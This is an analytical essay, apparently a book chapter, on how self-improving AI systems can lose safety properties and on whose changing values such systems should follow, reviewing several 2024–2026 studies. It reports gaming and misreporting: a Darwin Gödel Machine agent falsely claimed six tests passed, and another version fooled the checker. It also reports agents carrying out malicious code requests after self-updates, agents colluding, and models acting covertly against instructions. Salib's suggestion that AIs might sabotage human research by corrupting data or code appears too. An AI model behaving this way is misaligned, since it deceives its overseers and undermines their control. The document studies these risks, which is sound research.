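How fast the value drifts depends on how it correlates with the score. Suppose a loop tries ten changes per round and keeps the one that raises the score most. Each change also randomly raises or lowers an unmeasured trait, such as readiness to refuse harmful requests. Call the standard deviation of these effects one unit. If they are unrelated to the score, the trait drifts in no consistent direction and is typically about five units from its starting point after 25 rounds. If changes that raise the score tend to lower the trait, with a correlation of only −0.3, the trait falls by about 0.46 units per round on average, or over 11 units in 25 rounds.

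These numbers are invented, and real changes won't be so tidy. But even a conflict too weak to notice in any single change can dominate after a few rounds. With a correlation of +0.3, selection would strengthen the trait just as quickly, which is the basic argument for including safety in the score. When there is no correlation, the outcome is probably worse in reality than in this model, because a random change to a carefully trained behaviour is more likely to damage it than improve it.

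A system can drift towards caution as well as recklessness. Cursor's Composer began asking too many questions because its reward made questions safer than edits. But on many benchmarks, a system loses points if it stops to check or refuses a task, so optimising for those benchmarks probably pushes it towards recklessness.

A builder also can't always tell from a system's scores whether it learned the intended goal or another that earns the same scores. Peter Salib's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual environment. Each chest needed a key, and during training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The researchers then put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests. It collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it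 needed only half of them. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Scores from the first environment could not have revealed the problem, because an AI that valued keys would have behaved the same way there as one that valued chests.

This matters more for a system that keeps changing. A more capable version can do things its predecessors couldn't, so two goals that always led to the same behaviour may now lead to different behaviour. The update check will miss the difference if its tests cover only the old range of situations.

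### How small risks compound

Suppose a system starts with a constraint, such as never helping to make weapons, and each change preserves it with probability 0.999. The constraint survives *n* changes with probability 0.999 to the power *n*, which is about 0.37 for 1,000 changes. If update checks catch and repair nine in ten failures, the probability per change rises to 0.9999, and the probability of surviving all 1,000 changes rises to about 0.90. A product on Cursor's five-hour cycle would go through 1,000 changes in about seven months.

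If a system has twenty constraints, and each independently has a 0.90 chance of surviving the system's changes to itself, the chance that all twenty survive is only about 0.12.

The calculation assumes that the risk in each change doesn't depend on what happened in the others. It also assumes that a constraint is gone for good once a failure gets past the check. Neither assumption is realistic, and it isn't obvious whether they make the result too high or too low.

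The risk may differ between systems, for instance. Suppose that half of all systems hold a constraint so firmly that no change affects it, while the other half lose it with probability 0.002 per change. The average risk at the start is still one in a thousand, but the average chance that the constraint survives 1,000 unchecked changes is 0.57, compared with 0.37 if every system had the same risk. A long record of survival would then be evidence that a system belongs to the first group.

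On the other hand, the checks may get worse. Tests go out of date as the system changes, and a system that helps write its own tests may pass its faults on to them. If the checks catch nine in ten failures for the first 500 changes and none after that, the chance of survival falls from 0.90 to 0.58.

Another problem with the figure of nine in ten is that a builder can measure a catch rate only on faults it knows how to recognise. The faults that get through are unlikely to be a random tenth, because a test that cannot detect a certain kind of fault will miss every instance of it.

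### Can each generation align the next?

The most hopeful reply is that capable systems would repair such faults, because each generation could work on aligning the next. The online essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* makes a version of this argument in response to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People would need to align only the first system, which would be about as capable as a human researcher. That system would build a slightly more capable successor that it could still check, and the successor would do the same, so no system would have to align one far cleverer than itself. As the systems became harder to check, more AI labour would also be available to check them.

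The first system needn't be perfect either. According to the essay, it would be enough if it reliably followed instructions on research projects that take a person about a year. People could then ask it to build a system they could trust with two-year projects. The weaker system might seem unable to judge the stronger one's work, but the essay suggests two ways it could. Many copies of the weaker system could grade the stronger one together, or the weaker system could set problems to which it already had the answers, such as forecasting questions about past events. The second method works for forecasts, but there is no comparable answer key for whether a successor would still follow instructions when it had the power not to.

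In the discussion below the essay, one critic supposes that alignment has a 98% chance of surviving each step. A chain of 10 generations would then have an 82% chance of staying aligned, and the chance would fall below 50% at the 35th. If builders halve the size of each step, they need twice as many steps, so the chain becomes safer only if the risk per step falls by more than half.

The 98% calculation treats alignment as something that a system either has or loses for good. The essay's claim is that it comes in degrees and that later systems can restore what earlier ones lacked. A simple model shows what the disagreement comes down to. Let *e* be the amount of misalignment in one generation, and suppose that the next generation has

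*ce* + *d*,

where *c* is the share of old faults that gets passed on and *d* is the amount of new faults. If *c* is below 1, misalignment levels off at *d*/(1 − *c*), however long the chain. With *c* = 0.8 and *d* = 1, it settles at 5. If *c* is 1.1, because faulty systems do a worse job of aligning their successors, misalignment goes from zero to 57 in twenty generations and keeps growing.

The critic doubts that *c* would stay low, because alignment may consist of thousands of separate lessons that don't transfer well. For example, a supervisor that no longer makes up facts isn't much better at stopping its successor from flattering users. The critic also compares alignment to computer security, where programmers constantly fix holes but new features keep opening others. In the model, *d* would then rise as capabilities grow, so misalignment could increase even with *c* below 1.

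The argument also requires the first system in the chain to be aligned, at least on research tasks. Critics of the essay point to tests from 2025 in which models took covert actions against instructions. Further training made this rarer but didn't eliminate it. The essay's author replies that the behaviour was rare and that models which scheme only occasionally tend to report one another. This is somewhat reassuring about today's systems, but a system that isn't yet dangerous may still not be aligned.

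The closest thing to a test so far is Anthropic's experiment on whether weak models can supervise stronger ones. Its result was promising but didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models. So the hopeful argument is plausible, but nobody has measured *c* or *d* over even a few generations of capable systems.

### Would an AI decline to improve itself?

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks that a capable AI might refuse to start such a chain. Omohundro expected advanced systems both to improve themselves and to protect their goals. Salib's point is that these two drives conflict if the improved system might have different goals. The reasons people have for fearing a more capable AI would then apply to an AI that was thinking of building one. (Salib notes that an AI's "fear" can be a metaphor here, as long as the AI acts accordingly.)

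An AI can't ensure that its successor shares its values just by giving it the same training objective. Suppose people reward an AI for making paper clips, and it comes to value bending metal, which is how it makes them. It trains a better successor on the same reward, and the successor discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value that instead. The successor earns more reward, but it will use up the metal that the original wants to bend. To pass on its real goals, the original would have to find them among billions of weights, which people can't yet do either. An AI that edits itself instead of building a successor has the same problem, because the edited version could also end up with different goals.

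Salib argues that the outcome depends on the order in which AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning the improved version to itself.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Danger to people at first sight | Danger if this order is the likely one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise risk, align | Improves, then pauses until it can align | Moderate | Moderate or high |
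| Improve, align, recognise risk | Improves without a pause | High | Low |
| Recognise risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low | Low |
| Recognise risk, align, improve | Waits until it can improve | Low | Low |
| Align, recognise risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High | Low |
| Align, improve, recognise risk | Improves as soon as it can | High | Low |

The last column is lower in three rows because AIs would solve alignment early only if it were easy, and then people would probably have solved it too. Salib considers the third row by far the most likely, because most people can follow the argument that AI is risky, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs get their way, and that people will have time to solve alignment first.

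When Salib posted a shorter version of the paper on an online forum, readers objected that some improvements, such as faster chips, better tools or short-lived copies, hardly threaten an AI's goals. Salib agreed that these are less risky, but thought they would tend to bring smaller gains. One reader suggested that an AI could go in small steps and keep backups. Salib answered that a version whose goals had changed wouldn't want to go back, which is a good reason for someone other than the system to control the rollback.

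Another reader argued that the AIs most willing to improve themselves would be the wrong ones, those with simple goals, because they could more easily check that a successor shared their goals. An AI that cared about everything people care about would have to be more careful. Others doubted that simplicity makes much difference, since any goal has to get into the successor's weights somehow. An AI that expects people to replace it soon might also risk improving itself, because it would prefer a successor with roughly similar values to one with none of them. This last objection seems strong, as Salib himself says that people are likely to stop running old models once they have better ones.

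Salib also suggests that AIs could cooperate to hold back human research by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. He presents this as a way AI might save people from themselves, but a laboratory would lose control even if the AI's reasons were good.

Progress had not levelled off by late 2026, even though Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's model research under human supervision. Salib's argument is about AIs that decide for themselves whether to improve, so this doesn't refute it. He leaves out systems that people use as tools for improving AI and calls them "a serious danger". Most of today's self-improvement loops use AI as a tool in this way, so the caution he describes would do little to slow them.

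## What have experiments with self-changing systems found?

The main experiments of 2025 and 2026 found that agents tend to become less safe as they change themselves to do their tasks better, even when nobody is trying to corrupt them. It is hard to say how much less safe, because several of the most striking figures come from tests without a baseline or from cases the researchers selected because the agent had failed. The decline isn't inevitable. In one study, models rewrote programs to run far more efficiently, and the final programs were still correct because the software around the models fully tested every version.

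### Four ways for an agent to change

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested the widest range of changes. They use "misevolution" to mean self-change in a direction nobody intended, and they looked for it in agents that alter their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps and model calls an agent uses for a task).

To study changes to a model's weights, Shao and colleagues tested models before and after training on problems the models had set for themselves. All of these models handled harmful requests less safely after the training. In one such training method, Absolute-Zero, a single model alternates between inventing programming problems and solving them. When the researchers ran Absolute-Zero themselves on two 7-billion-weight models, safety fell gradually over 200 training steps.

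They also tested SEAgent, which operates a computer and trains on tasks chosen based on its recent failures. On a test of risky computer tasks, its rate of unsafe completions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) singles this out as the only screen-based case. In the examples that Shao and colleagues describe, the original agent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, and the retrained one did neither. They call this forgetting, because the new training seems to have overwritten earlier training. Models became less safe even when the data they generated contained nothing explicitly harmful.

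Researchers have known of this effect since at least 2023, when Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of data, can weaken a model's safety training even when the data is harmless. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) lists later findings. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model misbehave far outside that task. In 2026 Goel and colleagues found that training a model to be more helpful can damage its ability to keep private information in the setting where it belongs. A builder who fine-tunes a model can choose the data and mix in safety examples, but this is harder with self-training, because the model produces the data as it goes.

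An agent can become more likely to carry out harmful requests without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, built on the 480-billion-weight Qwen3-Coder, work for three rounds on SWE-bench, a set of ordinary bug-fixing tasks, and write down strategies from its attempts. They then sent it requests for malicious code. It refused 99.4% of them without the notes and 54.4% with them, and the share it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely on past experience without considering whether it applies. The *Cross-Scenario Survey* cites a similar result, in which experience from harmless tasks alone made later attacks on an agent more successful.

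In a second memory test, researchers wrote 40 cases in which a shortcut had earned good feedback in the past but would now harm the user or the company. One medical agent's memory showed that reassuring users had earned good feedback, so the agent told a user with a gunshot wound to try deep breathing. Seven leading models took the harmful option in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the memories. Because the researchers wrote the memories themselves, the test shows that misleading memories can lead agents to harmful choices, but it doesn't measure how often agents would form such memories on their own.

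They also let a customer-service agent build its own memory over 100 simulated conversations. It behaved steadily until about the 60th, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Each measurement used only ten test queries, so the exact timing is unreliable, but occasional tests are less likely to catch a sudden change than a gradual one.

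The results for tools are weaker evidence of drift. In each of 25 pairs of tasks, the first gave the agent a reason to write a tool, and the second gave it a chance to reuse that tool where security mattered. Eight models acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks on average. The worst model, GPT-4o, did so in 76%, which is the figure given in the paper's introduction. About half of the failures came from flaws in the tool, and the rest from careless use of a sound one. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records and left in ages and postcodes, which can also identify people. But the main results include no comparison with an agent that wrote new code each time, so they don't show how much of the risk comes from reuse.

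To study workflow changes, Shao and colleagues used a program called AFlow to find the best arrangement of model calls for solving coding problems. After 20 rounds, the refusal rate for malicious code requests had fallen from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the rate of harmful completions had risen from 54.4% to 83.1%. The winning workflow, which looked harmless, had the model make three attempts and then pick the best one. The selection step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful one.

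Refusals may also have fallen because the workflow makes three attempts. If it refuses only when all three attempts are refusals, and the attempts are independent, a refusal rate of 36.3% falls to 0.363³, or 4.8%, which is close to the measured 5.6%. The agent ran with little randomness, so its attempts were probably far from independent and the match may be partly luck. Still, the workflow could have become much less safe even if the model itself refused as readily as before.

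### Harm from ordinary requests

Das and colleagues designed SEABench to find out whether useful updates cause harm later, when the context has changed. They compare an agent *A*₀, before any updates, with the same agent *A*ₖ after *K* updates. Each task *q* in a set of tasks *Q* has a safety constraint *c*. If the agent's behaviour *y* satisfies the constraint, *ψ*(*y*, *c*) is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The agent's safety is its average score,

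*J*(*A*) = E[*ψ*(*y*, *c*)],

and misalignment has emerged if *J*(*A*ₖ) < *J*(*A*₀). This measures change, so an agent that was unsafe half the time and stayed that way would pass. The result also depends on the choice of *Q*.

The agent in SEABench is a personal assistant to a fictional user, with access to 89 files, including emails, calendars, health records and finances. It first does five ordinary tasks, gets feedback on how well it completed them, and may update one part of itself (its standing instructions, memory or tools). Das and colleagues then switch off the updates and give it five new tasks, all of which it could complete safely. A copy that never updated attempts the same tasks. None of the requests is harmful, and the agent never sees its safety scores.

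An assistant preparing for a medical appointment might need to combine a calendar entry, an email and an insurance record. If it learns to combine everything it can find, it may later send an employer far too much personal information. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes the general problem that an agent can keep a successful strategy but lose the conditions that made it appropriate.

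Updating raised task completion from 35.7% to 47.2%. But the updated agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%), while the copies that never updated failed none.

The zero is an artefact of the method, because Das and colleagues used a program that rewrote each test up to five times, searching for a version that the updated agent failed and the other copy passed. Across all the versions tried, which is a fairer comparison, the updated agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the other copies failed 833 (24%). In 514 cases only the updated agent failed, and in 242 only the other copy did. The updated agents still clearly failed more often, but only by about a third, and even these tests came from a search for failures. SEABench therefore shows that a search can find such failures, but not how often an ordinary user would meet one.

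The failure rate on the selected tests was 60.8% for Kimi K2.5, 40.8% for Grok 4.3 and 30.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Kimi K2.5 also judged every outcome, though this doesn't seem to have worked in its favour.

Agents that updated their tools failed most often, at 55.8%, compared with 38.8% for those that updated their standing instructions and 37.1% for those that updated their memory. One agent wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only on request, when it should have removed them by default. In standing instructions, a new rule beginning with "always" often overrode an earlier safety rule. Agents that updated their memory tended to lose track of where a piece of information applied. The ranking doesn't hold for every model. Memory updates had both the lowest failure rate of any combination of model and update type (18.8%, for Grok 4.3) and the highest (70.0%, for Kimi K2.5).

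### Can a closed society of agents stay safe?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that a society of agents cannot keep improving itself, remain completely isolated and stay as safe as it was at the start, all at the same time.

They represent human standards as an ideal probability distribution π* over everything the agents might write. *P*ₜ is the distribution of what the agents do write in round *t*. The measure of lost safety is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two,

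D(π*‖*P*ₜ) = Σ π*(*z*) log(π*(*z*)/*P*ₜ(*z*)),

summed over all possible texts *z*. It is zero when the distributions match, and it grows when the agents rarely write things that are common under the ideal. The argument has three steps.

1. In an isolated society, each state depends only on the one before. The agents therefore can't gain any information about π* that they didn't have at the start.
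2. In each round, the agents learn from a sample of *N* of their own outputs. A kind of safe behaviour with probability *p* is missing from the sample with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ.
3. Nothing in that round's training then maintains the missing behaviour, so it becomes rarer and is more likely to be missing next time.

Suppose one in a thousand outputs is a certain kind of refusal. A sample of 1,000 outputs will miss it 37% of the time, but a sample of 10,000 will miss it only about once in 22,000 rounds. The risk of missing a behaviour is therefore greatest when the behaviour is rare and the sample is small.

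The argument doesn't prove that decline is inevitable. Under step 1, information about human standards can't increase, but it could stay the same. The decline comes from step 3, which Wang and colleagues assume, and their formal result describes only what "typically" happens once some safe behaviour has become rare. The measure is also strange, because a society that settled on a few perfectly safe answers would count as less safe for lacking the variety of the ideal. Nine months later, the *Cross-Scenario Survey* still listed whether a loop without human input can preserve a safety property as an open question.

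Wang and colleagues also ran two small closed systems of agents built on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds. One changed its weights through a contest between an agent that wrote questions and an agent that answered them. The other built up a memory of conversations between agents. In both, attacks on the model's safeguards succeeded more often over the rounds, and scores on a truthfulness test fell. The first system was already easy to break at the start, when the average harmfulness of its answers under attack was 3.6 on a five-point scale. It rose to 4.1. Neither system had a counterpart that received outside feedback, so the experiment can't show that isolation caused the decline.

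The paper's other evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Wang and colleagues picked out conversations in which agents developed an invented lobster religion, went along with a post about destroying civilisation, or proposed a compressed language that people would struggle to read. They don't say how common such conversations were, or show that the agents had behaved better earlier. One of their cases begins with a user urging AIs to go on strike, and another involves an access key that apparently belonged to a person, although they call Moltbook closed.

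Few products resemble the closed setting, since Composer and Anthropic's "dreaming" both learn from sessions with real users. The nearest match is a training method such as Absolute-Zero, in which a model sets its own problems. A laboratory using it can still test the model from outside before release, so the model would be completely isolated, as in Wang and colleagues' argument, only if the laboratory chose that.

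### What the feedback rewards

Outside feedback helps only if it rewards the right behaviour. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, trained versions of a 4-billion-weight model to use a programming tool on hard maths problems. The models then went through five rounds of easy problems, where they could see a record of their earlier choices and rewards. Skipping the tool took less work and usually succeeded. In the version trained by reward, use of the tool on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The original model, without the extra training, ended with higher accuracy, at 50.3%. Han and colleagues call this a loss of alignment, but the models lost a good working habit rather than a moral rule.

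A second experiment suggests that experience can also discourage bad behaviour. Eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude, and collusion succeeded only if enough of them joined in. Training against collusion lowered the rate at first. When two or four colluders were enough, early successes spread and the rate rose again. When six or eight were needed, early attempts failed, which discouraged further collusion. The agents moved towards whatever had worked, as we would expect from the argument about selection in the previous section.

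Feedback can also be well intended but easy to cheat. *Darwin Gödel Machine* gives an example from a side experiment. When the model's input grew very long, it sometimes invented a tool's results instead of running the tool, and in one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used their loop to search for a version of the agent without this fault. They scored each version on three tasks, for a maximum of 2 points, using a check that looked for signs of invented results.

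One version made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored the full 2 by interfering with the signs that the check used to recognise invented results. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that cheating was more common when they left it visible. A builder who went by the score alone would have chosen the wrong version. Still, the first version is modest evidence that a loop can improve an aspect of safety when that aspect is part of its goal.

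In the main coding run, the researchers found no harmful behaviour, but they report no safety test from before and after it.

### When safety survived

The clearest contrary result comes from a different team, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026). In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, they had language models repeatedly rewrite small programs that decide whether an agent may act, for example by opening a file or publishing something for a user. In most cases the aim was to make the programs run more efficiently. Each series began with a correct program, and separate software recorded what every version did. To count as correct, a program also had to complete the permitted work, so one that blocked everything failed.

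In the main study, each series ran for 12 generations. Two methods ended with fully correct programs every time. One ran all the tests on each version from the start, and the other could also return to an earlier version that passed the current tests. With both methods, the programs cost over 43% less to run on average, not counting testing. So most of the benefit was possible without giving up safety.

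The same team also showed how this can go wrong. To save money, a program might store a user's permission instead of checking it every time. That is safe until the service lets users delegate permission, because someone can then withdraw it while the program keeps relying on its stored record. When the researchers introduced rules of this kind, 22 of the 24 programs written by GPT-5.6 Sol became unsafe, although they had passed every earlier test. The original programs, which checked each time, still worked.

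Detecting the problem wasn't enough to fix it. In another experiment, the researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own code for storing and choosing versions. While the old test scores remained in place, the unsafe program stayed on top in 22 of 48 series, even though every affected archive contained a correct one. After the researchers updated the scores, no top program was unsafe by the original tests, but 3 of the 48 still failed on new combinations of events.

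Keeping the current program when every replacement failed also caused trouble, because the current program had sometimes failed as well. The starting point for repairs mattered too. Of 42 faulty programs, 14 were unsafe after six generations of edits to the faulty code, compared with only one when the edits started from the original correct program.

These results apply to permissions, where software can check whether an action was allowed. No such test exists for many other kinds of harm, such as misleading answers.

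Shao and colleagues had less success with their repairs, which were mostly a sentence or two of extra instructions.

| What had changed | Measure | Before | After | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes from bug-fixing | Requests for malicious code refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Requests for malicious code refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Memories written by the researchers | Harmful shortcuts taken | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

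For the first and last rows, the researchers told the agent to treat its memories as reference and make its own decision. For the workflow, they added an instruction to the selection step to pay attention to safety. A short round of safety training after self-training raised one Absolute-Zero model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. An instruction to assess safety first worked much better against malicious code in outside software. With that instruction, the best of six models refused to use such software 69.0% of the time, up from 7.28%.

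Das and colleagues tested a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning. On Kimi K2.5, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of failures due to instructions or memory but only 54.8% of those due to tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool. Harmful outputs were unusually common in this test. If only one output in a hundred were harmful, the same error rates would produce about fourteen false alarms for each harmful output caught.

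### From small agents to frontier systems

Most of these agents went through no more than twenty rounds of change on a narrow set of tasks. Their models ranged from one with 4 billion weights to leading commercial systems. The evidence that harmless work can weaken safeguards in agents like these is fairly strong, because separate teams found this effect with different models and kinds of change. The evidence is directly relevant to a company that sells an agent that rewrites its own memory or tools without review.

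These experiments provide much less evidence about a laboratory that uses AI to build a more capable successor, because no agent in them did that. Laboratories can also give each new model extensive safety training, and the brief repair that Shao and colleagues tried is weak evidence of how well that works. The decline at a laboratory could therefore be much smaller. It could also be harder to detect, since a more capable system might recognise a safety test and behave well only during the test.

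Results are mixed on whether more capable models drift less. GPT-5 was the least likely of seven leading models to follow a misleading memory, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, also among the strongest, was the most likely. GPT-5.6 Luna failed half as often as Kimi K2.5 on SEABench. But when Zhang, Wang and colleagues changed the permission rules, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs became unsafe, while Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct. A model that is better at finding savings may also find more that work only while conditions stay the same.

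## Which human values should it follow when people's values change?

Those experiments judged agents by fixed standards, such as refusing to write malicious code. But the standards can also change over a product's lifetime as people change their minds, so a system can become misaligned even if it stays the same. A system that talks to millions of people may contribute to that change. If it then adapts to its users' new values, it may be following values it helped create.

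Nobody has found a rule for choosing between a person's earlier and later values that works in every case. A more practical option is to write the values down, let people revise them by a known procedure, and give the final say to someone who doesn't profit from the revision.

### What a system could follow

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, sets out six things that an AI system could align with. Four of them come apart clearly when values change: instructions, the preferences people show in their behaviour, the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, and moral principles. (The other two are the intention behind an instruction and a person's objective interests.)

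*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order her fast food.

A rule to follow instructions doesn't settle which of Alice's two conflicting instructions the assistant should obey. If it always obeys the latest, she can change her mind freely but can never commit herself in advance. If it obeys the earlier one, she has lost control of her own assistant.

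An assistant that follows her present preferences orders the food, and it keeps up with every change in them, good or bad. Gabriel objects that people want things that harm them, want to interfere with others, and adapt their wants to what they think they can get. Someone who has had few opportunities may ask for very little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that preferences shown through clicks and choices aren't a sufficient guide. Adaptation is a particular worry with a product that keeps changing, because users may get used to a worse service and stop complaining.

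A system that followed considered preferences could in principle distinguish a lapse from a real change of mind. A craving for fast food wouldn't count as a change of mind, but a preference based on new medical evidence that it was harmless would. However, nobody can observe what a better-informed Alice would want, so the builder or the system has to guess. A fully informed person may also still want to hurt someone.

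Moral principles change more slowly, because one user can't alter them. Under John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, people may do as they wish unless they harm others, so Alice gets her burger however often her views on food change. Gabriel favours principles, partly because they can respect a person's choices while also limiting them. He thinks the main task is to find a fair way for people who disagree to choose principles, rather than to discover the one true moral theory. Even principles chosen fairly can go out of date.

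### Too fixed or too responsive

Builders who fix a powerful system to today's values risk value lock-in, which EA Forum's *Value lock-in* defines as a state in which nobody can change the values that determine the long-term future. The philosopher William MacAskill made the idea well known in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). In a passage quoted in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), he compares society to molten glass, which can take many shapes until it cools. The same review calls it contentious that society is still soft and will later harden. According to *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), MacAskill wants open-minded values if lock-in is coming anyway, but thinks it would be better to remove the risk.

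In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans in 1800. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a mistake. People today are probably wrong about something comparable, and a system that enforced our values perfectly would enforce that error too.

A widely used system that answered moral questions by the same rules for decades could make those rules harder to question. A system that protected its goals in the way Omohundro described would resist correction when people did question them. No coding assistant is going to make a civilisation's values permanent.

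The opposite policy is to follow whatever people come to want. Carroll and colleagues continue Alice's story with an assistant that has learned to maximise her future satisfaction. During training, it got better results by soothing her worries about her health than by encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up content with her diet, although her earlier self would have been horrified. The company need not have intended this, because training kept whatever scored well, and changing what Alice wanted was easier than helping her eat better.

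### One user, two selves

Carroll and colleagues analyse such cases with a modified Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step for reward. In their version, the agent's actions can change the person's state of mind, *θ*, and each state of mind has its own reward function, *R*_θ. Leaving out the external situation, ordinary training maximises a sum over the agent's actions,

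*R*_θ(*a*₁) + *R*_θ(*a*₂) + … + *R*_θ(*a*_H),

without specifying which *θ* should do the judging at each step.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Bob doesn't believe in conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can show him some or leave him alone. He is a believer at the next step if it shows him some, and a non-believer if it leaves him alone. As a non-believer he scores each showing at −100, and as a believer he scores it at +100. Suppose there are three steps and Bob scores being left alone at zero whether or not he is a believer. The table gives the score for showing him theories at every step under each of the eight rules they compare.

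| Rule | Who judges | Score for showing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Show |
| Final | Bob as he is at the end | 300 | Show |
| Initial | Bob as he was at the start | −300 | Leave alone |
| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have been without the system | −300 | Leave alone |
| Constrained real-time | Bob at each step, but the system may not alter how his mind develops | Not allowed | Leave alone |
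| Myopic | Bob now, counting only the next step | −100 | Leave alone |
| Privileged | Whichever Bob the designer thinks is right | −300 or 300 | Depends on the designer |
| Unambiguous desirability | Both Bobs, who must each find the result at least as good as having no system | Fails, because the non-believer gives −300 | Leave alone |

The two rules that turn Bob into a believer resemble common practice. Recommender systems that learn from clicks use something like the real-time rule. Carroll and colleagues compare the final rule to the usual way of training language models on human ratings, since people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have changed their views.

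Most people would probably side with the rules that leave Bob alone. But if the system instead offered swimming lessons, which a nervous adult dreads at first and later loves, every number in the table could stay the same, and he would miss out on something good under the cautious rules. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story can reverse our judgement of the same mathematics. We therefore can't tell education from manipulation from the scores alone.

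The initial rule is also risky. If Bob is already a believer when the builder records his preferences, the system will keep him one, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him again later may not help, because a believing Bob will ask for more of the same. A product that retrains on its users' reactions every few hours, as Cursor's Composer does, collects recent preferences, but they are not independent of the product's own influence.

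The initial rule can also drive people away from the values it is meant to protect. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. His assistant motivates him to become one. He then hates life as a poet and scores every further step at −10, but the assistant is still doing well by his original values.

Limiting how far ahead a system plans might avoid these problems, but it creates another. Under the real-time rule, converting Bob loses 100 in reward once and gains 100 at every later step, so the total becomes positive only at the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than anything available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make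 the change. But a system that plans only one step ahead ignores later harm, such as the trust that clickbait loses after it gets a click.

Carroll and colleagues proposed the last rule in the table themselves. It guarantees that neither self is worse off than it would be without the system, but in many cases the only action it allows is to do nothing. They conclude that builders must either accept very cautious systems or make moral judgements about which influence is acceptable. They assumed that the builder knows every state of mind and its scores, so real cases are harder. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to serve.

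### Asking what people would want

In his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky tries to deal with changes in values by predicting them. In his first example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is for B, because he would choose B if he knew the facts.

Yudkowsky then extends this to everyone. An AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had matured further together. It would act where those wishes agree. Where the future depends on decisions people haven't made yet, it would leave the options open. If the predictions became too chaotic, it would stop or call a programmer.

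He meant this as a starting procedure that could replace itself with a legislature, a different AI or nothing at all, so the programmers' mistakes needn't be permanent. His first version required more agreement for steering people towards a particular future than for ruling one out. Two days later he made that requirement optional, because such caution could make the programmers' own first attempt too hard to replace.

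The two main objections listed in LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* are that the proposal is extremely difficult to carry out and that human values may not converge. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody could write it as an ordinary program, and expected to teach the task to a generally intelligent AI. But the builder would then have to trust that AI before it had worked out what people want. He answers the second objection by having the system act only where people's values converge. If they converge on little, the system will do very little, as under Carroll and colleagues' most cautious rule.

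*On the limits of idealized values* raises deeper problems with following the values a person would have under ideal conditions. These values may be indeterminate, because more facts, more time and different teachers might each give the same person different values. Choosing between the results is circular, because it requires values, which idealisation was supposed to supply. Idealisation also makes people passive, because it treats their future values as something to find out, when they partly decide for themselves who to become.

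The most serious objection in the case of a self-changing system may be that people couldn't check the result. Yudkowsky thinks a human helper should give way when a friend says "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", but he doesn't hold a superintelligence to the same rule. A system that overruled people because it had correctly predicted what they would want if they were wiser would look, from the outside, much like one whose values had drifted. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he also doubts that the past should have a veto over the future, for the reason his example of 1800 illustrates, and he leaves the question open.

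### When people and models learn from each other

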